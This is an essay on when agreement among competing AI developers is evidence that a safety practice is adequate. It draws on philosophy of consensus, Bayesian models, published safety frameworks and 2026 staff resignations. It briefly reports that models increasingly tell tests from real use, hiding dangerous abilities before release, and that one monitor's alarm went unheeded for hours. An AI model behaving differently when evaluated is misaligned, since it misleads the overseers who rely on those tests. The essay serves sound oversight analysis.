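# When agreement among competing firms is evidence that a safety practice is adequate

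## What agreement among competing firms can and cannot show

Firms in the same industry often guard against the same danger in the same way. People then cite this agreement to the regulators, auditors, judges and reviewers who assess safeguards from outside. In artificial intelligence, they argue that a safeguard is adequate because every leading developer uses it. They sometimes add that the developers are rivals and would be unlikely to choose the same safeguard without good reason.

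Treating agreement as evidence is often sensible. Most people who believe that HIV causes AIDS believe it because the specialists agree, and they are right to. But people also agree because they copied one another, because they want the same thing, or because they all learned the same mistake. Philosophers have studied how an outsider can tell these cases apart, mostly with scientists in mind. Much of what they found also applies to companies, and it usually weakens the case for treating the companies' agreement as evidence.

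### Common, best available, adequate

Someone who points out that all the leading firms use a safeguard may be trying to show that it is common, the best available, or adequate, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

A practice is common if most firms in an industry follow it (courts call this industry custom), and checking what the firms actually do is enough to establish that. A practice is the best available if no known alternative does better at a bearable cost. A practice is adequate if it meets a standard from outside the industry by keeping a stated risk below a stated acceptable level.

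Suppose five developers use the same filter to stop their models from helping people build biological weapons, and a government has decided that at most one in 10,000 serious attempts should succeed. One in 500 gets past the filter, and every other known method does worse. The filter is common and the best available, but it lets through twenty times as many attempts as the government allows. A sixth developer adopting it would not change that rate. The firms could truthfully say that nobody knows how to do better, but it might still be sensible to hold the models back until somebody does.

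When nobody has stated the risk or the acceptable level of it, people tend to treat "adequate" as meaning "no worse than the others", which is only a measure of common practice. How much evidence a reviewer should want also depends on what happens if the verdict is wrong. The philosopher Boaz Miller's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* describes Heather Douglas's argument that anyone who accepts or rejects a claim risks being wrong, and that the more severe the consequences of a mistake, the stronger the evidence needs to be. The same degree of agreement could be enough to accept a spam filter but far too little to accept a safeguard against weapons that kill thousands.

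### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They commonly publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they test for severe risks and what they will do about them. Many frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer commits to stronger safeguards. For instance, if tests show that a model could give a novice real help towards a biological weapon, the developer must add certain protections before releasing it.

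The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Most such efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law. In one example of agreement between firms, several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. The report also warns that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can escape notice before release. If every developer relied on tests with that weakness, they could all miss the same ability, and their agreement that a model was safe would be very weak evidence that it was.

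### When agreement is evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a layperson faced with two specialists who disagree should give weight to how many other specialists take each side. One of his examples is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru because they hold the same opinions, but even a thousand of them add no support to what the guru says. A rumour likewise becomes no more credible when more people repeat it uncritically.

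The formal version uses the likelihood ratio. For a safety practice, this is how many times more probable the observed agreement is if the practice is adequate than if it is not. Let H be the claim that a safeguard is adequate, and let X and Y stand for two firms' acceptance of that claim. Then

$$\frac{P(X, Y \mid H)}{P(X, Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

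The last fraction measures how much evidence Y's agreement adds once an observer knows X's position. If Y is just as likely to agree with X when the safeguard is inadequate as when it is adequate, the fraction equals 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. Goldman calls such a Y a "non-discriminating reflector". Y could follow X in 80% of cases or in 40% and still be one, so long as the rate does not depend on whether X is right.

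Suppose the first firm would adopt a safeguard with probability 0.8 if it were adequate and 0.4 if it were not. Its adoption then gives a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of adequacy. If a second firm copies the first nine times out of ten regardless of the safeguard's quality, the ratio is still 2 after both have adopted it, and even after a tenth firm has copied too. If the second firm instead ran its own tests, with the same probabilities and with errors unrelated to the first firm's, adoption by both would raise the ratio to 4.

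Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can add evidence. The second person can reach the conclusion independently of the first, as when two people witness the same event or run separate experiments. Or the second person can start from the first person's reasons, think of objections the first never considered, and accept the conclusion only after answering them. A developer that reads about a safeguard in a competitor's framework, tries hard to break it, fails, and then adopts it has given a real second opinion, even though it got the idea from the competitor.

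On Goldman's view, anyone who relies on agreement among firms has to give some reason to think that the firms judged separately, because people who work in the same field very often take their views from a common third person or group. He therefore rejects a suggestion that he attributes to the philosopher John Pollock about outsiders who don't know how a second opinion came about. Pollock's suggestion is that, without evidence to the contrary, they may treat the opinions as independent and count them.

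Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle might mislead because a follower may choose carefully whom to follow. A firm that copies only rivals with a good safety record is more likely to copy an adequate safeguard than an inadequate one, so the last fraction in the formula is above 1 and the firm's agreement still counts as evidence. Copying adds no evidence only when the firm copies without regard to quality.

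Another problem with Goldman's test is that it assesses people one at a time. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), points out that people are widely thought to reach a better-founded answer by debating a question than by working alone, even though debate makes their opinions depend on one another. Large research communities also divide up the work, so everyone relies on other people's results. A test that discounts opinions for all such dependence seems too strict.

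Aviezer Tucker, a philosopher of history, avoided the problem in a 2003 article by looking at groups. In *Consensus and Historiographic Knowledge*, Tucker (2004) applies the idea to historians, arguing that their consensus indicates knowledge when the group is uncoerced, heterogeneous and sufficiently large. Soviet biologists' agreement on Trofim Lysenko's theory of biological adaptation fails the first condition, since those who rejected the theory risked the Gulag. Heterogeneity is the most important condition. No part of the group may share a property other than knowledge, such as an interest, an ideology or a boss, that would explain why its members agree. Tucker compares this to a controlled experiment, in which the researcher can credit an effect to the treatment because the subjects have nothing else relevant in common.

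The number of experts who agree matters because a small group can share a hidden bias. Godfrey (2025), in *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus*, quotes Tucker's example of four scientists who agree, who might be a professor, her assistant, her former student, and a junior colleague who needs her vote for tenure. Tucker is comfortable with a consensus of hundreds of people in different places, institutions and professions. If only a handful of experts are competent to judge, he says that they may well know the answer, but that their agreement isn't evidence that they do, so an outsider has to follow their reasoning instead.

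Miriam Solomon had by then described how even a large and varied group can go wrong. In her 2001 book *Social Empiricism*, as Miller recounts it, she lists influences that lead scientists to prefer one theory to another. Some are empirical, such as a theory's successful predictions, while others, such as pride, ideology and a taste for simplicity, are unrelated to its success. She reads the history of science as showing that the non-empirical influences often add up, so that people with different biases arrive at the same theory and neglect a rival with successes of its own. She therefore considers a consensus justified only when one theory has all the empirical success, which is rare. Solomon's paper *Consensus in Science* (2001) goes further and denies that consensus has any special status as a sign of truth, rationality or progress.

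Miller's example is peptic ulcers. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors believed that excess acid caused them. The rival theory was that bacteria caused them, but a prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of it, and its supporters had much lower standing. Accepted physiology also made it seem implausible that bacteria could live in the stomach. Drug companies had little reason to back the bacterial theory, because it implied that a single course of antibiotics would replace years of patented antacids. These separate causes all favored the acid theory. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics to get the bacterial theory a hearing. He and Robin Warren won the Nobel Prize for the work in 2005.

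Tucker answers Solomon that many different biases are unlikely to produce one consensus. Each bias would have to push its own subgroup to the same conclusion, and the probability of that is a product of numbers below 1, which shrinks as the number of biases grows. Miller replies that this is the probability of complete unanimity, which is tiny for any large group. If each of 100 people is 95% likely to hold a view, the chance that all 100 hold it is about 0.6%, but the chance that at least 90 do is about 99%, and 90 out of 100 is a consensus by any ordinary standard. (Tucker published a rebuttal in 2014.) Tucker's argument is weaker still for firms, because there are so few of them. If each of 12 firms had a 95% chance of adopting a safeguard for some commercial reason of its own, whether or not the safeguard worked, all 12 would adopt it 54% of the time. With five firms, all would adopt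 it 77% of the time.

Like Tucker, Miller asks whether knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement, but he changes the conditions. He requires us to rule out three other explanations first. The group may be right by luck, like someone who reads the correct time off a stopped watch. Misleading evidence or a shared prejudice may have led everyone to the same mistake. Or the members may have agreed for reasons unrelated to truth. His example of the last is a 1956 report on atomic radiation by the US National Academy of Sciences. The geneticists who drafted it disagreed seriously about safe doses and hid their disagreement, partly because they feared physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and partly because they thought the public could not cope with uncertainty.

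Knowledge is the best explanation, according to Miller, to the extent that an agreement meets three conditions:

- **Shared standards.** The parties mean the same thing by their terms and accept the same kinds of evidence. A United Nations conference on population in Cairo in 1994 produced a consensus document in which, on one scholar's analysis, key terms such as "reproductive rights" stayed open to different readings. Two developers that both promise "rigorous testing" may have agreed on no more than that.
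- **Varied evidence.** Different methods appear to point the same way, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence that points elsewhere. For a safeguard this might mean deliberate attacks, records of misuse after release and outside audits, all with similar results.
- **Social diversity.** The people who agree differ in background, employer and interest. Miller asks the reader to imagine several kinds of study which all find that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, and then to learn that tobacco companies funded every one. The evidence looks as varied as before, but the funding now explains the agreement better than knowledge does.

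The last of these is the most disputed. Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, reports the philosopher Jacob Stegenga's view that stricter methods of assessing evidence can serve the same purpose as diversity, and that too much diversity interferes with those methods. The dispute hardly matters for companies, because the concern there is a common financial interest, and both sides would want some way to control for that. Miller also cautions that an agreement that fails the conditions may still be correct, and the parties may have excellent reasons for it. The failure means only that the agreement adds nothing to those reasons, so a reviewer has to examine the reasons themselves.

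In *Disagreement and Consensus in Science*, Dellsén doubts that outsiders can easily check any of this, since judging how varied the evidence is comes close to doing amateur science, and judging a community's standards and make-up comes close to doing amateur sociology of science. He suggests looking at the pattern of opinion instead. Experts who agree on one claim while disagreeing about neighbouring ones are probably drawing on different evidence, which makes their agreement more trustworthy. He also argues that a consensus with a few dissenters is normally better evidence than unanimity, because unanimity on a complicated question suggests groupthink. The point about dissenters does not help much with five firms, because so small a group can easily be unanimous. The point about neighbouring questions is more useful here. Developers who disagree about where to set their capability thresholds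 but still choose the same safeguard are less likely to have taken everything from one template. Professional reviewers can also check more than the layperson Dellsén has in mind, since they can often ask the firms for documents.

### Why firms are a harder case than scientists

Very few companies are frontier developers. Only 12 had new or updated frameworks in 2025, far fewer than the hundreds Tucker has in mind, and counting only "leading" developers usually reduces the number further. Dellsén remarks that it is awkward even to speak of a scientific consensus among two or a few people. Tucker's advice for small groups is to follow their reasoning. That seems right for firms too, so a developer that cites its competitors' practice should expect to be asked for its own test results.

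Firms also publish positions, which are different from beliefs. Philosophers distinguish believing a claim from accepting it, which means adopting a policy of treating it as true. People can accept a claim they do not believe because doing so serves a purpose. Miller treats even scientific consensus as a kind of acceptance, so this alone does not disqualify companies' agreement as evidence. But a company's published position can serve more purposes, such as reassuring customers or forestalling regulation, and an engineer who thinks a safeguard is weak may work for a firm whose framework relies on it. When five frameworks agree, an observer learns about five policies, but not what the people who tested the safeguard think of it.

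Every frontier developer also has a financial interest in judging its safeguards adequate, because otherwise it has to spend more or wait before releasing its model. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may sponsor trials mainly of drugs that already look promising, but the gap is too wide for an outsider to ignore. Because the developers all have the same interest in a favourable answer, the group fails Tucker's test of heterogeneity in the respect that matters most.

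In the passage that Godfrey reproduces, Tucker would also discount dissenters who are so alike that a particular bias explains their dissent, as with creationists who reject evolution. With a safeguard, the bias may instead be among those who agree. If those who call it adequate all sell AI models, and the critics include academics, government testers and security researchers with little in common, then a common interest explains the agreement better than it explains the dissent.

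Rivalry is the best reason to still give the firms' agreement some weight. Goldman allows that an outsider may presume partial independence among scientists who are expected to criticise one another. Competing firms have an added motive to criticise, because a developer that exposes a rival's weak safeguard may win its customers. If competitors had the means to break a safeguard for two years, would have profited from breaking it, and reported nothing, their silence is evidence that the safeguard is adequate. The evidence is stronger if they then adopted the safeguard themselves.

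Competitors check each other's safeguards only under certain conditions. A competitor needs enough access to test the safeguard, and customers or regulators have to care about the result. The competitor must also not depend on the same safeguard, because exposing a flaw in it would then damage its own product. The motive to look for flaws is therefore strongest while firms use different safeguards, and it fades as they converge. By the time every leading developer uses the same one, competitors may have stopped checking it.

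### The order of the checks

A reviewer who hears that all the leading firms use a safeguard should first establish what they agree on, because the same words can cover different practices. The reviewer should then estimate roughly how much evidence the agreement could provide at most. This can be expressed as the effective number of judgments, which is the number of independent judgments that would carry as much information as the firms' correlated ones. Judgments are independent if one being wrong does not make another more likely to be wrong. If even a generous estimate falls short of what the stakes require, the reviewer can ask for direct evidence at once.

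A reviewer traces where the practice came from and looks for shared causes, such as a common template, adviser or incentive, that would make the firms agree whether or not the practice is adequate. The reviewer also asks what each firm gains by agreeing, and whether a bad practice would have come to light. That depends on outcome feedback, meaning results that reach the people who chose the practice and would show them if it failed. The reviewer can then decide how much weight common practice deserves, a question on which courts already have rules, and what the firms would have to do differently for their agreement to count for more.

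## Establish what the firms agree on

Two companies can both promise to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, and then run tests that have almost nothing in common. Whether they agree depends on how closely one looks, and it helps to separate four levels of agreement:

1. The firms use the same words. Anyone can check this by reading what they publish.
2. They have the same stated policy. To check this, a reviewer replaces each key term with the firm's own definition and asks whether the same facts would oblige both firms to do the same thing. Invented cases help, such as a model that assists trained biologists but not beginners.
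3. They follow the same practice. Published policies cannot establish this. It takes test logs, system settings, records of exceptions and interviews with the people who run the safeguard.
4. They get the same measured effect. The evidence here is results from one common test, or from tests that somebody has shown to be comparable. An example is the share of skilled attempts that get past each firm's filter.

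To meet Miller's condition that the parties mean the same thing by their terms, firms need at least the same stated policy. Only agreement on measured effect is directly relevant to whether a practice is adequate, and someone still has to compare that effect with an acceptable level. Firms can also get the same effect from different practices, if quite different filters stop the same share of attempts.

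Outsiders can't easily tell whether a firm's practice matches its policy. In October 2024 Anthropic published a review of its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it reported two lapses that someone who had read only the policy would not have known about. The company had finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. That is easy to accept for the delay, but a test without those techniques may miss a dangerous ability.

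### What METR counted

METR compared the safety frameworks of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a research organisation that tests AI models, and it first proposed such frameworks in 2023. Twenty companies had promised to publish one by the time of the comparison.

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks. All twelve include accountability, a procedure for updating the framework, and deployment safeguards, which are measures to stop people from misusing a model once it is available. Eleven include security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and nine deal with when and how often to run tests. Eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven deal with full elicitation, which means testing in a way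 that does not underestimate the model.

The counts suggest broad agreement, though the more demanding commitments tend to appear in fewer frameworks. Only six frameworks contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

METR worked from published texts, so its counts show that the firms use the same words and, in places, have the same stated policy. METR notes that some of the policies differ substantially. For example, Cohere is one of the twelve developers with deployment safeguards, but the risks METR lists for its framework are malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. A reviewer therefore can't infer from the count that all twelve guard against biological weapons.

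xAI comes closest to a claim about measured effect, because it states some of its limits as numbers. Its model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and should be dishonest less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. However, the biology and chemistry questions belong to an internal test, so other firms cannot easily show that they do as well or better.

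METR's counts also go out of date quickly, and at least one of the twelve frameworks has already changed a great deal. METR compared version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but the company replaced it with a complete rewrite in February 2026 and had revised that rewrite four times by July. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer commits the company to hold back regardless of what its competitors do, so the count of eight for halting development may now be too high. Anyone who cites METR's numbers should first check the current text of each framework.

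### One threshold in four frameworks

Help with biological weapons is one of the dangers the frameworks cover most often. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft each set a capability threshold for it. The table breaks down the wording that METR reprints from December 2025. Where a firm has several thresholds, the table uses the one closest to the other firms' thresholds. Microsoft grades risk from low to critical, and the table uses its "high" threshold.

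| Developer | Whom the model helps | Compared with what | How much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Not stated | Helps them "significantly" to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it |
| OpenAI | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" help that enables them to create a known threat |
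| Google DeepMind | People or groups with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Microsoft | People of medium skill, such as a science education, for known weapons; PhD-level experts for new ones | Not stated at this level | "Meaningful uplift" in developing and delivering a weapon |

All four firms hold that a model needs more protection once it would substantially help people of modest training or means. They agree on this policy but could still disagree about whether a given model has reached the threshold.

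One reason is that the firms describe the people differently. OpenAI's novice has some relevant technical background. Microsoft seems to class a similar person as medium-skilled, and it places help for low-skilled people only at its top level of risk. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to resources, not skill. A well-trained biologist with little money would count as low-resourced for Google DeepMind but not as a novice for OpenAI.

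The baseline a firm compares its model with can matter even more. Suppose that each year's models multiply a novice's chance of success by 1.5. After five years the chance is about 7.6 times what it was, and a firm that compares its model with the tools of 2021 would measure the whole increase. Amazon's framework instead compares a model with other publicly available research or tools. If those include last year's models, the newest one adds only a factor of 1.5. With a moving baseline like this, a firm's models might never reach its threshold, even if the total help from AI had grown a lot.

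None of the four firms puts a number on the amount of help. Three describe what a model's users could do, while Google DeepMind describes expected harm, which also depends on how many people try to cause it. A model that helped a great many users slightly might therefore cross only Google DeepMind's threshold. OpenAI's wording covers creating a threat, whereas Anthropic's and Microsoft's also cover deploying or delivering it. If the wording is read literally, a model useful only for creating a threat would cross OpenAI's threshold but perhaps not the other two.

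Anthropic's threshold has also changed since December. Version 2.2 covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but by July 2026 Anthropic had limited the threshold to chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

The four developers define their thresholds for biological weapons differently, so if all four report that a model is below the threshold, they are reporting four different findings. A reviewer could ask each firm to apply the other three definitions to its own test results. This would take far less work than running new tests, and it would show whether the firms agree about the models or only about the name of the threshold.

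### Shared headings and low scores

METR recorded whether each element was present, while Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, asked what the frameworks of twelve companies commit them to do. They adapted 65 weighted criteria from established risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who makes and checks the decisions. The researchers scored each company on every criterion and gave supporting passages and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

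These scores are compatible with METR's high counts. For example, all twelve frameworks in METR's comparison deal with accountability, but Stelling and colleagues gave seven of their twelve companies zero for involving internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

The researchers' finding on risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept, matters most for claims of adequacy. Every company scored below 25% on defining it. The companies' thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Firms that have not clearly stated an acceptable level of risk cannot yet have agreed that their safeguards meet it. Several companies instead measure risk relative to their competitors. The researchers warn that this could let standards weaken across the industry, since each firm would still be no worse than the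 rest.

The study also calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. If all the frameworks had the same content, the two figures would be equal, so the 36-point gap is a rough measure of how much the frameworks differ under their shared headings. The gap is widest for governance, where the best commitments together would score 75% and the median is 20%. For risk analysis and evaluation, the best commitments together would score only 39%, so a company could not make up most of the shortfall by copying its competitors.

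The scores also have limits. The researchers all worked at SaferAI, an organisation that also rates AI companies, and three of them helped write the risk management framework behind the criteria. They acknowledge that the scoring involves judgment and that a company's practice may differ from its documents. Like METR's counts, the scores concern stated policy and cannot establish what the firms do or how well it works.

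Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since the industries they compare it with have had decades of practice. A defender of the developers could go further and argue that firms in a young field should differ in their practices. Nobody yet knows which tests and safeguards work best, so twelve firms that try different approaches may learn faster than twelve that follow one standard, and an early standard could lock in a mistake.

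This is a reasonable defence of the companies, but anyone who makes it concedes that they have not yet agreed on much, so it does not help those who want to cite their agreement. It also does not explain why the frameworks leave out the same things. Most companies scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and if nearly every company leaves out a practice, nobody learns whether it would have helped. Trial and error is also a poor way to learn about irreversible harms, which is one reason Stelling and colleagues give for wanting developers to look for risks before any harm occurs.

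### Who disagrees inside the firms

A firm's published position can also hide disagreement among its own experts. Miller's example of the 1956 American report on atomic radiation comes from work by John Beatty, a philosopher and historian of biology. Beatty's *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006) examines how a group of scientists settled on a maximum acceptable dose of radiation, a technically hard and politically important question. It argues that concerns about credibility, authority and expertise shaped how the group weighed the benefits of reaching a consensus. Experts in that position may publicly endorse a view as "jointly accepted" while still disagreeing about it.

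The geneticists on the panel had each estimated how many children in later generations radiation would harm. They had hoped for similar numbers, but their estimates were very far apart. (Scholars still dispute whether the panel went on to misrepresent these estimates.) The members agreed on a dose limit while disagreeing about how much harm radiation would do. A scientist could reasonably support a limit despite this disagreement, because the country needed one. But the public would have been wrong to take the agreed limit as a sign that the experts agreed about the harm.

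Disagreement at two frontier developers became public on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, not on the safety staff. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He also said that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

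Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models behave as intended, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, though he believed the company was trying its best. Hubinger wrote this while still working there, so a reviewer should not assume that everyone who stays at a company is satisfied with its safeguards.

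David Robinson's departure from OpenAI bears more directly on the frameworks because he was the main drafter of version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, the version METR compared, according to 程 (2026) in *OpenAI安全团队持续地震！负责人离职，三名员工因泄密被开*. He had also led the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough" (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026), and he blamed the culture more than any missing rule. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

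Robinson argues, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), that OpenAI has thrived by trial and error, and that the failures this approach inevitably produces become more serious as the models become more capable. 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of his essay, describes one of his examples. During a training run, a monitoring system raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and two and a half hours passed before someone stopped the run by hand. Another developer with the same monitoring policy might react within a minute, and comparing the two frameworks would not reveal the difference.

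OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers at about this time, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) quotes an objection from Joshua Achiam, who was OpenAI's chief futurist until July. He did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but he wanted to know what kind of information could justify such a drastic step. Without knowing that, outsiders have no good way to tell whether the dismissals were related to disagreement about safety.

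These events are weak evidence about any particular safeguard. Coxon objected mainly to the race between companies and Robinson mainly to a culture, and neither objection is a test result. People who resign publicly may also differ from those who stay. Some online commenters wanted such critics to disclose how much company stock they had held and sold. But employees who stay have salaries and stock to protect, so their silence is weak evidence too. The departures are better evidence about how to read a framework. If a framework's main drafter thinks AI firms are not careful enough, a reviewer should not treat the document as its drafters' judgment that the company's safeguards are adequate.

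A reviewer who wants that judgment has to ask for it. Anthropic gives its staff a channel for reporting suspected breaches of its policy, and in early 2026 it added a way to raise informal questions about them. That could reveal departures from the policy, but an employee who thinks the policy itself is too weak has no breach to report. The reviewer could instead ask each firm for written estimates from the people who tested the safeguard, made separately and before any discussion, along with any objections they raised. The 1956 panel had collected such estimates, and the public would have learned more from the spread among them than from the agreed limit.

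## Calculate how much the agreement could be worth

Once a reviewer knows what the firms agree on, they can use a short calculation to estimate how much evidence the agreement could provide. The inputs are rough, but the calculation shows which of them matter most and often sets an upper limit on the strength of the evidence.

### Five endorsements, two answers

Suppose that a reviewer gives a safeguard a 30% chance of being adequate before hearing from any firm. A firm that examines the safeguard endorses it with probability 0.9 if it is adequate and 0.4 if it is not. Let H be the claim that the safeguard is adequate, and let E be the endorsements the reviewer observes. Bayes' rule gives the probability of H in light of E:

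$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H)\,P(E \mid H)}{P(E)}$$

The same rule gives the probability of "not H". Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(E), which appears in both:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A 30% chance means odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. One endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, which raises the odds to 0.96 and the probability to 49%.

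If five firms endorse the safeguard and their judgments are independent, their ratios multiply. The combined ratio is 2.25 to the fifth power, about 58, and the probability rises to 96%. If four of the firms copied the fifth, as the followers in Goldman's example copy their guru, the reviewer still sees five endorsements, but the ratio stays at 2.25 and the probability at 49%.

### When one cause can move every firm

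Most real cases lie somewhere between these two. To model them, suppose that with probability 0.2 a shared cause, such as a common template, makes every firm endorse the safeguard whether or not it is adequate. Otherwise the firms judge independently, as before. If all n firms endorse, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.9^{n}}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.4^{n}}$$

The likelihood ratio is about 1.8 for one firm and 2.6 for two. It is highest, at 3.3, for four firms, then falls to 2.7 for eight and 2.1 for twelve. The probability that the safeguard is adequate therefore peaks at 58%. After twelve endorsements it is 48%, slightly less than a single endorsement would give if there were no chance of a shared cause.

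The ratio also cannot exceed 5, however many firms endorse the safeguard and however good they are at recognising an adequate one. The top of the fraction is a probability, so it is at most 1, and the bottom is at least 0.2. A ratio of 5 would raise a starting probability of 30% to 68%.

More generally, the highest possible likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the probability that a shared cause would make every firm endorse an inadequate safeguard. A reviewer who starts out 30% confident that the safeguard is adequate needs a ratio of about 44 to reach 95%. If the probability of such a cause is above 2.3%, the reviewer can't reach 95% through endorsements alone, however many there are.

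The ratio falls as the number of agreeing firms rises above four, because unanimity is evidence of a shared cause. Twelve firms judging independently would all endorse an adequate safeguard only 28% of the time, and an inadequate one about once in 60,000 times. With a shared cause, all twelve would endorse it every time. After seeing twelve endorsements, the reviewer should raise the probability of a shared cause from 20% to 75%. If there was a shared cause, the endorsements are not evidence of whether the safeguard is adequate.

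In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) apply the same reasoning to police identity parades, in which a witness tries to pick the offender out of a row of people. They take their error rates from an experiment in which witnesses missed the offender 48% of the time. When the offender was absent, 80% of the witnesses picked somebody, so with six people in the row, an innocent suspect had about a 13% chance of being picked. The researchers then assume that a few parades are biased, for example because the suspect stands out, and that each witness at a biased parade picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty.

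If a suspect has a 50% chance of being guilty before the witnesses are consulted, and 1% of identity parades are biased, unanimous witnesses can never raise the probability of guilt to 95%, however many there are, and the probability starts to fall after the third. If only one parade in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at five witnesses, and ten who agree are weaker evidence than three.

A post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, also called *Too good to be true*, called the conclusions mostly reasonable but a bit exaggerated. It objected to a news report's statement that increasing agreement eventually leaves the witnesses no better than a random guess, and said the result seemed to depend heavily on an assumption of independence. The criticism has some merit. In the model, ten witnesses at a fair parade would all pick a guilty suspect only about once in 700 times, so bias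 is the more likely explanation when they do. Real witnesses who all had a clear view of the offender might agree much more often.

The fall in the firms' ratio also depends on an assumed probability. If each firm endorsed an adequate safeguard with probability 0.99 instead of 0.9, the ratio would rise slightly, from 4.4 for four firms to 4.5 for twelve, and the ceiling would still be 5. A reviewer can therefore rely on the ceiling more than on the claim that extra endorsements weaken the case.

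Gunn and colleagues also assume that bias is equally likely whether the suspect is innocent or guilty. The equivalent assumption for firms may be too pessimistic, because they may all follow a good adviser. Suppose the adviser has a 0.4 probability of leading every firm to endorse a safeguard if it is adequate, and a 0.1 probability if it is inadequate. As the number of firms grows, the ratio then settles at 0.4/0.1 = 4 instead of falling to 1, and the ceiling is 10. The endorsements then amount to the adviser's single judgment, so the reviewer might as well ask what the adviser knows.

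### What a dissenter adds

Gunn and colleagues cite a rule of ancient Jewish law that required a court of 23 judges to acquit a defendant if all of them voted to convict. (The Talmud explains the rule by the need to leave a day for new points in the defendant's favor.) Their model suggests a statistical reason, which is that at least one vote to acquit makes it less likely that something had biased the whole court.

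The effect can be enormous. Suppose that eleven of the twelve firms endorse the safeguard and one refuses. In the shared-cause model, a shared cause would have moved all twelve, so the refusal rules it out. The ratio is then

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.4}\right)^{11} \times \frac{0.1}{0.6} \approx 1{,}250$$

and the probability that the safeguard is adequate is 99.8%, compared with 48% when all twelve endorse it.

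No reviewer should believe that figure, because it assumes that a shared cause moves every firm without exception. If each firm had even a 1% chance of resisting the cause, the ratio would fall from 1,250 to about 15. With a 5% chance it would be 5.4, compared with 3.1 for unanimity, so one dissenter would still help, but with most of the advantage gone.

The reviewer should therefore ask whether any influence that might have swayed the eleven firms would also have swayed the twelfth. If the eleven all hired the same consultant and the twelfth did not, its refusal does not show that the eleven judged independently. More dissent would not necessarily strengthen the case for the safeguard, since with four refusals out of twelve the ratio is about 0.5, which is evidence against it.

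Dellsén's *Consensus versus Unanimity* uses an example to show how a few dissenters can make agreement stronger evidence. A layperson knows that at least 51 of 100 experts accept a theory, and sees a 1% chance of groupthink, meaning that virtually all the others uncritically adopted the majority's view. Without groupthink, each of the others accepts the theory with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. The theory is best supported when 95 of the 100 experts accept it, while acceptance by all 100 supports it only about as much as acceptance by 86.

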